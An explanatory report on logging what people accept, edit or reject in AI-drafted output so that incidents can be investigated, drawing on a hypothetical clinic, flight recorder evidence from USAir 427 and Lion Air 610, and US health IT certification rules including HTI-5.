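# Recording what people reject or change in AI output, as evidence for incident investigations

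## Why investigators need to know what people refused or changed

In many organisations, an AI system drafts a letter, recommends a decision, raises an alert or proposes an action, and a person decides whether to use it. An AI output is anything an AI system produces for a person to use or approve, and the reviewer is the person who decides what happens to it. When harm follows, investigators usually start from what the organisation finally sent, signed or did. They can seldom tell from this what the system first proposed, what the reviewer changed, or which similar proposals other reviewers had already rejected.

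In a hypothetical clinic, AI drafts replies to patients' messages. One draft contains advice to keep taking a tablet that the patient should have stopped. A nurse corrects the appointment date but leaves the medication line unchanged, and sends the message 11 seconds after opening the draft. The patient follows the advice and is harmed. Two weeks earlier, a colleague had discarded a draft with the same medication error, and nobody else learned of it.

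An investigator who has only the sent message knows that the clinic gave dangerous advice, but not whether the AI wrote the faulty line or the nurse typed it over a correct draft. The message also does not show what else the nurse saw on the screen, such as a medication list or a warning, or that someone in the same clinic had already caught the fault.

The style of a text is little help in working out whether a person or an AI wrote it. In one test summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, health professionals judged 20 replies to patients, half written by a language model and half by doctors. They recognised 73% of the model's replies but only 50% of the doctors', no better than chance. Disclosure notices are not much more useful. A sample draft printed in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic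 Communication* ends with a notice that software generated part of the message and that a named person reviewed and edited it. The notice does not identify which part was generated, and it appears in the draft before anyone has reviewed it.

A problem similar to the clinic's occurred in London. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to a hospital about tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his medical record listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina instead, and placed the hospital in "Health City". A doctor speaking for the National Health Service said that a staff member had spotted the mistake, got distracted, and accidentally saved the original version instead of the corrected one. If so, someone reviewed and corrected the summary, but the filed record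 looks the same as if nobody had. The explanation rests on the doctor's word, though a stored copy of the abandoned correction could have confirmed it.

### What counts as accepting, changing or refusing

A few terms need fixed meanings, because everyday words such as "used" and "reviewed" blur the differences an investigator cares about.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Using an AI output unchanged, or letting a proposed action go ahead | A receptionist sends a drafted reply about opening hours as it stands |
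| Edit | Using an AI output after changing it | The nurse corrects the appointment date and sends the message |
| Rejection | Declining to use an AI output, whether by refusing it, discarding it or doing something else instead | The colleague discards the draft with the medication error |
| Override | A rejection in which the person's own decision replaces the system's | A doctor dismisses an alert against a drug and prescribes it anyway |
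| Decision record | The stored account of one reviewer's decision on one AI output | An entry that holds the nurse's draft, the message sent and the time of each step |
| Incident | An event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm | The patient takes the tablet on the clinic's advice and falls ill |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, for example because a reviewer caught the error | The same bad advice, two weeks earlier, never reaches a patient |

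Marking a message "edited" doesn't show which parts the person changed. The label would be accurate for the nurse's message, even though the nurse accepted the AI's wording in the only line that mattered. An edit can also leave almost nothing of the draft. In a 16-week trial at a Dutch hospital, described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started 529 of 919 replies from the AI's draft, but only 227 of those 529 kept more than a tenth of its text. A log that recorded only whether the draft was used would have had the same entry for all 529.

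An investigator needs both the AI's draft and the edited version, because the size of a change doesn't show how much it matters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, the number of small changes that turn one text into another, among the common measures in research on AI-drafted replies. But turning "keep taking" into "stop taking" changes only three letters, and correcting a date changes about as many characters. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, call edit distance a superficial metric, and for an investigation they are clearly right.

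### Three uses of a rejection

The colleague's discarded draft could have served as evidence that a person at the clinic had exercised judgement over the AI, a warning that the system was getting medication wrong, and an example a developer could use to improve the model. Organisations often talk as if one log will serve all three purposes.

Investigators need evidence of human judgement because organisations routinely defend an AI system by saying that a person checks its work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring oversight does not prove it, and asks for rejection and correction rates, reasons, review times and proof that reviewers were free to decide. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act has separate requirements for logging and oversight of high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that these systems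 can log events automatically, while Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively in use. A company could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to show that anyone could have refused the system's output. Neither article applied yet in October 2026.

A rejection is better evidence than an acceptance, since an acceptance looks the same whether the reviewer agreed, half agreed or never read the draft. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons answer patients' questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit the AI's drafts directly, they changed 34 of 144. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong", which would count as agreement in a log. Rejections can be ambiguous too. People reject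 drafts because they are too long or sound cold, and *Just AI Governance* warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight unless someone also reads the cases.

A rejection works as a warning only if it reaches someone who can fix the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone stops or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone watches many outputs and redesigns or retrains the system. In this framework, the person overseeing outputs in real time can flag problems to those overseeing the system. At the invented clinic, the colleague protected one patient but didn't flag the problem, quite possibly because the software had no button for it.

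Hospitals have seen this failure with an older technology, the pop-up alerts that warn doctors about a prescription or a missing test. Doctors who override an alert can often type a reason. *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* (Miliard) describes how researchers at Partners HealthCare, an American hospital group, gathered 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts from US institutions. Five of the 68 came to light through those typed reasons, and only because a student reading overrides for another purpose noticed how annoyed the doctors were. "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" one had written. The doctors wrote as though someone would read their comments, but the software sent them to nobody. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy, Ray and colleagues, 2019) followed this up and found that the number of comments on an alert did not predict whether it was broken, but strongly negative comments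 were associated with faults, so counting refusals can miss problems that the written reasons reveal.

Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive, design or govern alerts at a Boston hospital. One clinical lead knew of only one way for users to report problems, the comment section, "which most of the time is very angry".

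When clinicians discard most AI drafts, one more discarded draft doesn't warn anyone of a problem unless the reviewer attaches a reason. Chen and colleagues examined 1,570 drafted replies from Stanford's clinics, of which clinicians had used 132 and discarded 1,438. The discarded drafts averaged 0.69 errors each, against 0.27 in the used drafts. But a few kinds of error, including failing to escalate a patient's care and departing from clinical guidelines, were slightly more common in the used drafts. Those differences are weak evidence, because they are about one percentage point and a language model labelled the errors, matching a physician's exact labels on only half of a 100-message check. They are still what one would expect, since a reviewer will discard a draft with the wrong name in the greeting at once, whereas a fluent but wrong sentence about a tablet can pass several reviewers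 before one recognises the error. The other reviewers most need to hear about that kind of refusal.

Users' decisions to accept or reject AI output also serve as training data. Cursor, whose code editor suggests a programmer's next change, handles over 400 million suggestion requests a day and trains its model on these decisions. At that scale, an occasional mislabelled decision hardly matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plug-in that reports an acceptance when the user presses the Tab key, and "accepted=False" if the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass. The plug-in therefore records the same entry whether a programmer read the suggestion and judged it dangerous or was answering the phone. These entries give developers a workable signal about what people tend to like, but an investigator would be wrong to treat one as proof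 that a person had considered and refused an output.

Training on edits causes a worse problem, because the model can learn errors that remain in the edited text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to improve a model from the changes people make to its drafts. The simplest method is to train the model to produce the edited version. In the nurse's message, the edited version has the right date but the wrong tablet advice, so the model would learn the harmful advice as part of a text that a professional has corrected. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which deals with clinicians' edits to AI-drafted documentation, warns against assuming that every edit can be used as the right answer.

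A log for training can also leave out most of what an inquiry needs, because training a model does not require a record of who refused its draft, whether that person was allowed to, or whom they told. Data collected for other purposes can have similar gaps. Chen and colleagues, who were building an automatic error checker, kept the AI's draft, the final reply, the sender and the date of sending. To protect privacy, they removed what they did not need. With those fields, an investigator could prove that the AI wrote the tablet line, but would have no record of the 11 seconds or of any reason.

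### The questions an investigation asks

After an incident, an investigator needs answers to these questions about the reviewer's decision, and about earlier decisions on similar outputs:

1. What did the system show the reviewer?
2. What did the reviewer do with it?
3. Who was the reviewer?
4. What authority did the reviewer have to refuse or change it, and how much time?
5. For what reason did the reviewer decide that way?
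6. Whom did the reviewer tell?

Each calls for its own fields in the decision record, and some are much harder to answer afterwards than others.

To answer the opening question, an investigator first needs the first draft, meaning the AI output exactly as the reviewer first saw it. Sometimes the investigator also needs the data the AI used to write it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, recommends that developers keep what a tool returned to the system, since the ordinary activity log may not contain it. If the clinic's AI had looked up the patient's prescriptions and received an out-of-date list, the draft may have accurately reflected that list, in which case retraining the model would not fix the problem.

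Whether the nurse had the authority to change the line could reverse how investigators judge the case. If the clinic forbade nurses to alter medication advice, the nurse was following the rules by leaving the line alone, and the clinic had asked them to approve a sentence they had no power to correct. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a plain log of actions shows what happened but not whether a person had the authority and a usable window to intervene.

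Time is easier to record, but still hard to interpret. The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study spent an average of 28 seconds on each answer when they could edit the draft directly, and 50 seconds on the answers they changed. By comparison, 11 seconds looks hasty for a message with a correction in it. But the surgeons' times varied widely, and they were taking part in a study, not answering messages between patients. Investigators would need the clinic's monthly figures to tell whether 11 seconds was a lapse or the normal pace of work.

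The reasons for rejections are lost soonest, and a count of rejections cannot recover them. In April 2023, staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, suddenly began overriding one alert far more often. The alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that charts showed the rise but not its cause, and that a technical review found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews helped explain the rise. The hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and bedside nurses at the site with most of the overrides thought that enforcing isolation rules was somebody else's job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff.

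Who is responsible can depend on who was told. If the colleague reported the discarded draft to the clinic's manager, and the manager left the system running, the clinic knew about the fault for two weeks before the nurse opened the second draft. If the colleague pressed "discard" and went on to the next patient, only the colleague knew, and the clinic had provided no obvious way to report the fault.

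## What flight recorders show about people and automation

Aviation investigators have long had to work out what a pilot did and what a machine did within the same few seconds. An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound, and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements from the controls, computers and moving parts. The data recorder stores what the person did, what the automation did and how the aircraft responded as separate signals on one clock, a principle that also applies to decision records.

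Suppose the rudder, the movable panel on an aircraft's tail that swings the nose left or right, goes hard left. An investigator cannot tell from the rudder's position alone whether the pilot pushed the left pedal or a fault moved the rudder. If the recorder also stored the pedal's position, the investigator can check whether they match. The London patient's filed summary had no equivalent of the pedal's position.

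### The signals an airliner must record

The American rule on flight data recorders, 14 CFR 121.344, lists 91 signals, which engineers call parameters. The table groups some of them and gives their numbers from *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the rule's text in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR). The last column gives rough equivalents for the nurse's message at the invented clinic.

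| Kind of signal | Parameters in the US list | Rough equivalent at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Time (1); radio keying or another reference for matching the data to the voice recording (8) | The time of each step |
| Person's input | Pitch, roll and rudder pedal inputs (12–14); trim inputs (82–84); forces on the wheel, column and pedals (88) | The nurse's changes to the text |
| Automation | Autopilot engagement (10); modes of the automatic flight control system (25) | The AI's first draft |
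| Response | Positions of the main control surfaces (15–17) | The message as sent |
| Display and warnings | Master warning (30); format of the electronic displays (55–56) | What else was on the nurse's screen |

The list includes the forces because a control's position doesn't show how hard a pilot is pushing it. A jammed pedal hardly moves, whether the pilot is resting a foot on it or pressing with full strength.

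The number of parameters an aircraft must record depends on its age. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88 listed parameters, while some built before late 1991 need only 18. Many entries apply only "when an information source is installed", so that airlines don't have to fit a new sensor just for the recorder. Operators must also check the recorded values against the actual quantities across their full range, and keep the documents needed to convert the stored numbers back to real units.

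A flight recorder has to run from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll. Nobody chooses in flight which moments to keep, so investigators also get the uneventful stretches and can compare what a pilot did in an emergency with what the same pilot did a few minutes earlier. A log that stores only rejections of AI output would not give investigators this baseline.

### USAir 427: who moved the rudder?

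On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. Its data recorder recorded only 11 parameters. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took four and a half years to reach a conclusion, longer than it had spent on any other aviation accident in its 32-year history.

The board concluded that the aircraft had flown into another plane's wake and that the pilot had responded with right rudder, but the rudder most likely went fully left. One sliding part of a valve in the rudder's hydraulic unit had probably jammed, and a second part had then travelled too far and reversed the pilot's command. A recorder that stored only the rudder's position would have made it look as though the pilot had pushed the wrong pedal.

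Investigators had to decide between two explanations, a rudder fault and a pilot's mistaken input. The NTSB's full accident report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), describes the indirect evidence they used. They ran computer simulations of the crash and analysed thumps, clicks and engine noise on the voice recording. Outside specialists studied the pilots' speech and breathing, and a separate study measured how hard a pilot can push on a rudder pedal. The team also flew tests in aircraft wakes, examined hardware from dozens of planes, and compared the crash with two other 737 events, in 1991 and 1996. Much of this work replaced measurements that a recorder capturing more data would have supplied, and the report still words its central finding as "most likely".

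The board had asked for better recorders long before it finished its investigation. In February 1995 it sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, three recommendations, one marked urgent, that recorders capture more parameters. It wanted airlines to upgrade their 737s by the end of that year. The FAA's rule, issued in July 1997, required even most older jets to record rudder pedal input and rudder position, but it covered fewer parameters than the board had requested and gave airlines until August 2001 to comply.

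When the investigation closed in March 1999, the NTSB said that the FAA's slowness had "significantly hampered investigators". It cited a Metrojet 737 whose rudder had moved without explanation the month before. That aircraft was due for major maintenance in the spring, but its recorder would not be upgraded for another two years. Crews were still reporting odd rudder behaviour, and the board warned that if another 737 crashed before the upgrade deadline, investigators would probably lack the data to explain it.

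In its new recommendations, the NTSB asked for 737 recorders to store the forces on the wheel, column and pedals, and the commands of the yaw damper, an automatic system that also moves the rudder. It wanted both recorded at least twice a second, because a recorder that samples too rarely can miss a brief movement. With those signals, an investigator could tell apart a pilot's push, an automatic command and a fault. The current rule in the eCFR requires them only for 737s built after August 2000, with a deadline of February 2011, nearly 12 years after the request.

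The delay matters when planning a log for AI output because organisations tend to discover which field they needed during their first serious investigation, when it is too late to collect it for that case. If adding the field to existing systems then takes years, the next investigation may lack it too.

### Lion Air 610: counting overrides is not enough

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Its data recorder had stored 1,790 parameters, far more than early flight recorders could hold. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, uses them to trace almost second by second how the pilots and an automatic system worked against each other.

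The pilots and the software were moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, in opposite directions. The stabiliser pivots to hold the nose up or down, and adjusting it is called trimming. A cockpit scale shows its position in units, from 0 for fully nose-down to about 17 for fully nose-up. Pilots trim with electric switches on the control wheel. On the 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also trimmed the nose down by itself when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

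MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this aircraft that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but this also reset it. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. Neither the flight manuals nor the pilots' training had mentioned MCAS.

The table shows nine of the cycles in KNKT's timeline. The captain flew the first five. At 23:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over, and the first officer flew the rest. The timeline gives the pull on the control column only for the last three.

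| Automatic nose-down trim began (UTC) | It lasted | Pilot's nose-up trim lasted | Trim position afterwards | Pull on first officer's column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | 6 s | 7 s, then 1 s | 6.27 units | – |
| 23:26:17 | 4 s | 4 s | 5.6 units | – |
| 23:29:38 | 4 s | 7 s | 5.6 units | – |
| 23:30:18 | 6 s | 9 s | 5.5 units | – |
| 23:30:38 | 5 s | 3 s | 4.8 units | – |
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 units | – |
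| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 units | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units, before the pilot's input | 93 lb |

MCAS began once more at 23:31:53, and the recording stopped a second later.

From the time the crew raised the flaps until the end of the flight, KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots. In the 21 cycles before the handover, the automatic trim ran for about 96 seconds and the crew's opposing trim for about two minutes. In the last minute, the first officer made five nose-up inputs against four completed automatic commands, but the inputs lasted only 10 seconds in total, while the commands lasted 23. A log that only counted overrides would not show this change, and the crew would seem to be keeping up with the automation throughout.

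Even the durations of the trim commands understate the problem, because with the flaps up MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches did. At 23:31:00, eight seconds of automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 5.4 units to 3.4, a rate of a quarter of a unit per second. Shortly afterwards, four seconds of the first officer's trim recovered half a unit, an eighth of a unit per second. To tell whether the pilots were offsetting the automatic trim, investigators needed the stabiliser's position as well as both sets of commands. The captain had generally brought the stabiliser back above 5 units, and the aircraft began to descend rapidly when it was at about 1.5.

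The first officer was pulling on the column as hard as he could, with a force that reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms), but the column could no longer overcome the automation. US certification rules allow for no more than 75 pounds, even briefly with both hands. Without the force readings, someone might conclude from the short presses that he was hardly trying.

The short presses also made the situation worse. KNKT describes three ways out: leave the trim switches alone, to avoid resetting MCAS; hold them long enough to undo all of its trim; or cut power to the trim motor with a pair of switches between the pilots. Brief presses reset MCAS and left most of its trim in place, so another nose-down command could add to it. A count would still record each press as a successful override, because it interrupted or responded to the automation.

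#### Testing an assumption about the pilots

The separate traces also let investigators check Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. In its safety analysis, Boeing treated an unwanted MCAS command as manageable because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. KNKT found that the crews of this flight and the one before it pulled back on the column within two to three seconds, but did not consistently trim away the force on the column, which Boeing had assumed they would do. If the recorder had stored only whether the pilots reacted and how fast, the data would have appeared to confirm Boeing's assumption.

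Organisations make similar assumptions about people who review AI output, and a log that stores only "reviewed" and a response time has the same weakness. The nurse at the clinic did react quickly to the draft, by correcting the date.

#### What the pilots could see

The recorder stored the readings of both angle sensors, which differed by 21 degrees from the takeoff roll onwards, but the pilots could not see this difference. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator. About a fifth of airlines had chosen the indicator, not including Lion Air. An investigator who had the data but did not know that the alert was inactive might think the crew had ignored an obvious fault.

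Other parts of the display are also missing from the data. When a light warns of a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel, the recorder stores only the general caution signal that the light sets off. KNKT could infer some of the missing information. On earlier flights with a different faulty sensor, for example, the speed and altitude data have a jagged pattern that means they were invalid, and invalid data make warning flags appear on the captain's screen. KNKT could not infer what the pilots noticed in the same way. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, had been going almost continuously since takeoff, and KNKT thought its noise could have stopped the pilots hearing the trim wheel turn.

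The voice recording contains some information that the measurements lack. While the captain was trimming against MCAS, the first officer looked for and then read out a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and answered air traffic control. When the captain handed over control, he did not mention that he had repeatedly trimmed the nose up. KNKT could not determine why. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to explain, or may have expected the first officer to notice.

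### The flight the evening before

The data recorder held data from 19 flights, including the one that had brought the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening. That flight had the same faulty sensor and the same repeated nose-down trim, but it landed safely. The way its crew reported this near miss contributed to the accident on the next flight.

Engineers in Denpasar had fitted the sensor that day to fix an earlier fault. Their procedures required them to write down the readings from the installation test, but the engineer did not. After the crash, the engineer gave investigators photographs as proof that the test had gone well. KNKT found that the clock in one cockpit photograph showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and that those of the test equipment came from a different aircraft. It never established whether anyone had done the test properly. An automatic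 record of the readings would have settled the question without relying on the person whose work was under examination.

On the evening flight, the captain noticed that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer, who soon found the column too heavy to hold. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned them that the aircraft was diving. After 12 MCAS activations, and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. A few minutes later he reconnected it, but the nose-down trim started again almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand, with a wheel, for the rest of the flight.

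Investigators could see this because the recorder stored the automatic command and the stabiliser's position separately. At each cutout, it recorded a nose-down command but no matching stabiliser movement, so KNKT inferred that the crew had disconnected the motor. If the recorder had stored only a single combined trim signal, each cutout would have looked like any other pause.

The people who needed this information that night did not have it. The captain reported in the aircraft's maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He left out the stick shaker, which had rattled for about 96 minutes, because he thought the faults he had listed had caused it. He also did not mention the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing.

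KNKT counts the incomplete log among the factors that contributed to the accident. The engineers in Jakarta worked from the entries they had. They flushed part of the air-pressure system that feeds the instruments, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the aircraft passed, and released it at 2:30 in the morning. Their instructions for those two disagreement warnings did not include checking the angle sensor's readings. If they had found the switches in the cutout position, they would at least have had a reason to ask why. The missing information mattered more to the next crew, on flight 610, because the previous crew had already found an action that stopped the nose-down trim and nobody on flight 610 used it.

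A complete entry might not have saved the crew. They did not discuss the logged problems in the voice recording of their preparations, so they may not have read the log, or may have read it and thought the faults were fixed. The evening captain had talked to the engineer in Denpasar about the replaced sensor before taking off, and KNKT thought this had helped him identify the problem. This is some evidence for telling the next person about problems directly as well as writing them down.

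The captain had also sent the airline an electronic safety report, which came closer to the truth than the maintenance log. He wrote that the speed trim system, an older automatic function on the 737, was "running to the wrong direction". He did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout in this report either. A duty manager who received the same account thought it described an everyday technical problem. The safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

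The aircraft's recorder held a detailed record of the override the whole time, but investigators would open it only after the accident. Until then, the engineers and the next crew depended on what one tired or preoccupied person might choose to write. As with the colleague's discarded draft at the clinic, nobody saw the record in time for it to serve as a warning.

### Where the comparison with AI output breaks down

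An aircraft has a fixed set of moving parts, so engineers can list the signals worth storing before it flies. Each signal has a unit and a known range. Subtracting nose-down trim from nose-up trim gives a meaningful result because the two act in opposite directions. Edits to a text have no such scale. The nurse's correction to the date neither opposed nor supported the advice about the tablet, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

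Inferring what someone saw on screen is also harder with AI drafts. KNKT could tell from invalid data which flags must have been on the captain's screen, because the same data always produce the same flags. A language model can produce different drafts from the same request, so the clinic would have to store the draft the nurse saw. An investigator could not reliably recreate it from only the patient's question and the name of the model.

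A flight recorder keeps storing the position of the controls, so it leaves a continuous record of hand flying even when the pilot does nothing. Reading AI output leaves little record beyond the time it took, and no measurement like the 103 pounds of force on the column shows how hard a reviewer tried. The closest equivalent may be repeated attempts, such as deleting the same sentence each time the system puts it back.

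Neither kind of record contains a person's reasons unless someone states them. Investigators know why the evening captain left the stick shaker out of the log because he survived to explain and had a single, frightening flight to remember. A reviewer who handles dozens of drafts a day may not remember the relevant one by the time an investigator asks.

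## What hospitals record when clinicians overrule software

When hospital staff open, add to or change a patient's electronic health record, the software writes an entry to an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what. A basic entry identifies the user, the patient, the time, the kind of action (such as viewing, adding, changing, deleting or printing) and the kind of information involved. Unlike the Lion Air maintenance log, the trail doesn't depend on anyone's memory, because the software writes the entries automatically.

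At the invented clinic, the audit trail could show that the nurse sent the reply 11 seconds after opening the draft. If the medication list is on a separate screen, the trail could also show whether the nurse opened it in between. But an audit trail logs activity in the patient's record, and a discarded draft may never enter that record. The colleague's near miss two weeks earlier might have left only an entry showing that someone had opened a patient's message.

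Overriding an alert usually leaves a fuller entry. The software can store which alert appeared, what the clinician did, and a reason picked from a list or typed in. An investigator can learn the clinician's stated reason from the override entry and what the clinician looked at before deciding from the audit trail.

### What a count of rejections can show

Some health record software brings in a patient's medication list from another hospital or clinic and asks a clinician which entries to add. A footnote in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule from ASTP/ONC, the US government office that certifies health record software, gives figures for how many entries clinicians reject. In test results for 2024, clinicians using Oracle Health's software added about 491,000 outside medications a month and rejected 2.69 million, or roughly 85% of the total.

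ASTP/ONC cited the figures as "evidencing active review". They show that clinicians don't add everything the software offers, which would be the worst kind of inattention. But a clinician might reject an entry because the drug is already on the patient's list, because the patient stopped taking it years ago, or because the other clinic recorded the wrong drug. Only the last reason indicates an error. Someone who clears the whole list without reading it would also add to the 2.69 million. These lists are not AI output, but a count of discarded AI drafts also fails to show why clinicians discarded them or whether they read them first.

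### The American rule on feedback

A US regulation, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), requires some software to store more than a count. *Decision support interventions*, the government's guide for developers, reproduces the rule's text. A decision support intervention is advice that software gives during care, such as an alert or a recommendation. Developers choose whether to seek certification, but hospitals and doctors in certain Medicare programmes must have certified software, so the rule affects most of the American market.

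Certified software must let users give feedback on some of these interventions and let a limited group of staff export it in a form that a computer can process. The export must include at least six fields. In the invented entry below, a doctor dismisses a warning about two drugs.

| Required field | Invented entry | What an investigator may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Warning about warfarin with ibuprofen | The wording on the screen and the data that triggered it |
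| Action taken | Dismissed | Whether the doctor changed the prescription afterwards |
| User feedback, if any | "Stopped ibuprofen last week" | Any reason at all, if the doctor typed nothing |
| User | The doctor's name | Whether the doctor had authority to override the warning |
| Date | 3 March | The time of day and how long the warning was open |
| Location | Ward 4 | Which patient the warning concerned |

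The most awkward gap is that the six fields do not identify the patient. If the doctor dismissed the same warning for three patients on 3 March, an investigator could not tell from the six fields alone which dismissal came before the harm. They would have to match the export with the audit trail, which does identify patients. The six fields are only a minimum, so developers can add a patient identifier and an exact time, and a hospital buying software has good reason to ask for both.

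The rule also doesn't specify who will read the feedback. Developers must make an export possible, but hospitals don't have to run one or answer a doctor who reports a fault. The Partners HealthCare comments about malfunctioning alerts would have met the requirement for user feedback even while nobody was reading them.

### Why a dismissed prediction may leave less behind

The feedback requirement covers only evidence-based interventions, which apply rules that people have drawn from research or clinical guidelines. It does not cover predictive interventions, which use a model that has learned patterns from training data.

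Suppose a hospital has two alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One appears when a patient's temperature and heart rate pass limits set in a guideline. The other appears when a model estimates that the patient is at high risk. If a doctor dismisses the guideline alert, certified software must be able to export the dismissal and any comment. This requirement doesn't cover the model's alert, even if both alerts appear on the same screen and the doctor dismisses them with the same button. A developer may still record both dismissals.

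The regulation's text does not explain the distinction. One possible reason is that many predictive tools only display a score next to a patient's name, so the doctor takes no action that the software could record. That would not explain leaving out a model that interrupts a doctor with a pop-up.

The limit is poorly suited to incident investigations. Investigators can usually reconstruct a guideline alert by applying the published rule to the patient's data. They may not be able to reconstruct a prediction if the developer has since updated the model or the patient's data have changed. There is therefore more reason to store what the doctor saw and did when the tool is predictive.

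The rule did require information about the predictive tools themselves, called source attributes. These include the intended patients and users, known risks, the training data, test results, and whether the developer meant the output to inform, augment or replace a clinician's management of the patient. An investigator could use that last item to judge whether a hospital had relied on the tool for more than its developer intended. Developers also had to analyse risks such as unreliability and unfairness in the predictive tools they supplied, and take steps to reduce those risks.

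The government is now removing these requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final version of the rule proposed in 2025 ends the source attributes and the risk management duties. In its proposal, ASTP/ONC explained that developers had told it most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. Developers also objected that the duties applied to certified health record companies but not to many other technology companies selling similar AI. The office had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now saw no evidence of such benefits.

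It also wrote that it had no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having used a source attribute. This is weak evidence that nobody did. Hospitals had begun to receive the software only at the start of 2025, less than a year before the proposal, and the rule required access for only "a limited set of identified users", so many doctors may never have been able to open the information. Hospitals and developers would normally keep any log of who had opened it private. The complaint about unequal treatment is more persuasive, but extending the duties to the other companies would also have answered it, if the office had the power to do so. The office acknowledged that its authority was limited.

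Once the change takes effect, the certification rule would require neither a description of the model nor an exportable record of a doctor dismissing its warning. A hospital that wants either will have to get it through its contract with the developer.

### The proposal to drop the audit requirements

The same proposal, known as HTI-5, extended well beyond AI: in December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, the requirements for certified health record software. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists all 13 privacy and security criteria for removal, which would happen on the day the final rule took effect.

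Three of the 13 deal directly with audit trails. "Auditable events and tamper-resistance" and "auditing actions on health information" cover recording users' actions and protecting those records from alteration. "Audit report(s)" covers producing a report from the records, for example for the week before an incident.

The "amendments" criterion covers patients' requests to correct their records, not changes clinicians make to AI drafts. The software must let staff attach the correction, or the refusal and the patient's request, to the disputed entry. This could help someone like the London man with the false diabetes diagnosis by preserving evidence that he had complained.

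ASTP/ONC argued that the privacy and security criteria cost more than they were worth. Meeting them does not prove that a hospital complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which hospitals must follow with or without the criteria. The Medicare programmes require hospitals to have the certified security functions but not to use them. Some people had also thought certification involved more than it did, for example that developers had to test their software by trying to break into it.

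The office also argued that it had meant to let developers connect their products to outside security software, but they had built their own functions instead, which caused trouble for hospitals that wanted a single outside audit log for all their systems. Such a log could help an investigator, since an AI drafting tool, a messaging system and a health record may each record part of what happened. However, an outside log can only store what each product sends to it. If the health record software doesn't send a record that a doctor dismissed an alert, the outside log won't include the dismissal. Removing the criteria would have made it easier to choose an outside log, but would not have guaranteed that the log received anything useful.

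As an alternative, the office asked for comments on keeping the three audit criteria and dropping the rest, including amendments. It reasoned that audit functions could help identify fraud and support civil and criminal investigations by federal and state authorities. It did not list patient safety investigations among its reasons, though they rely on the same entries.

#### What the final rule changed

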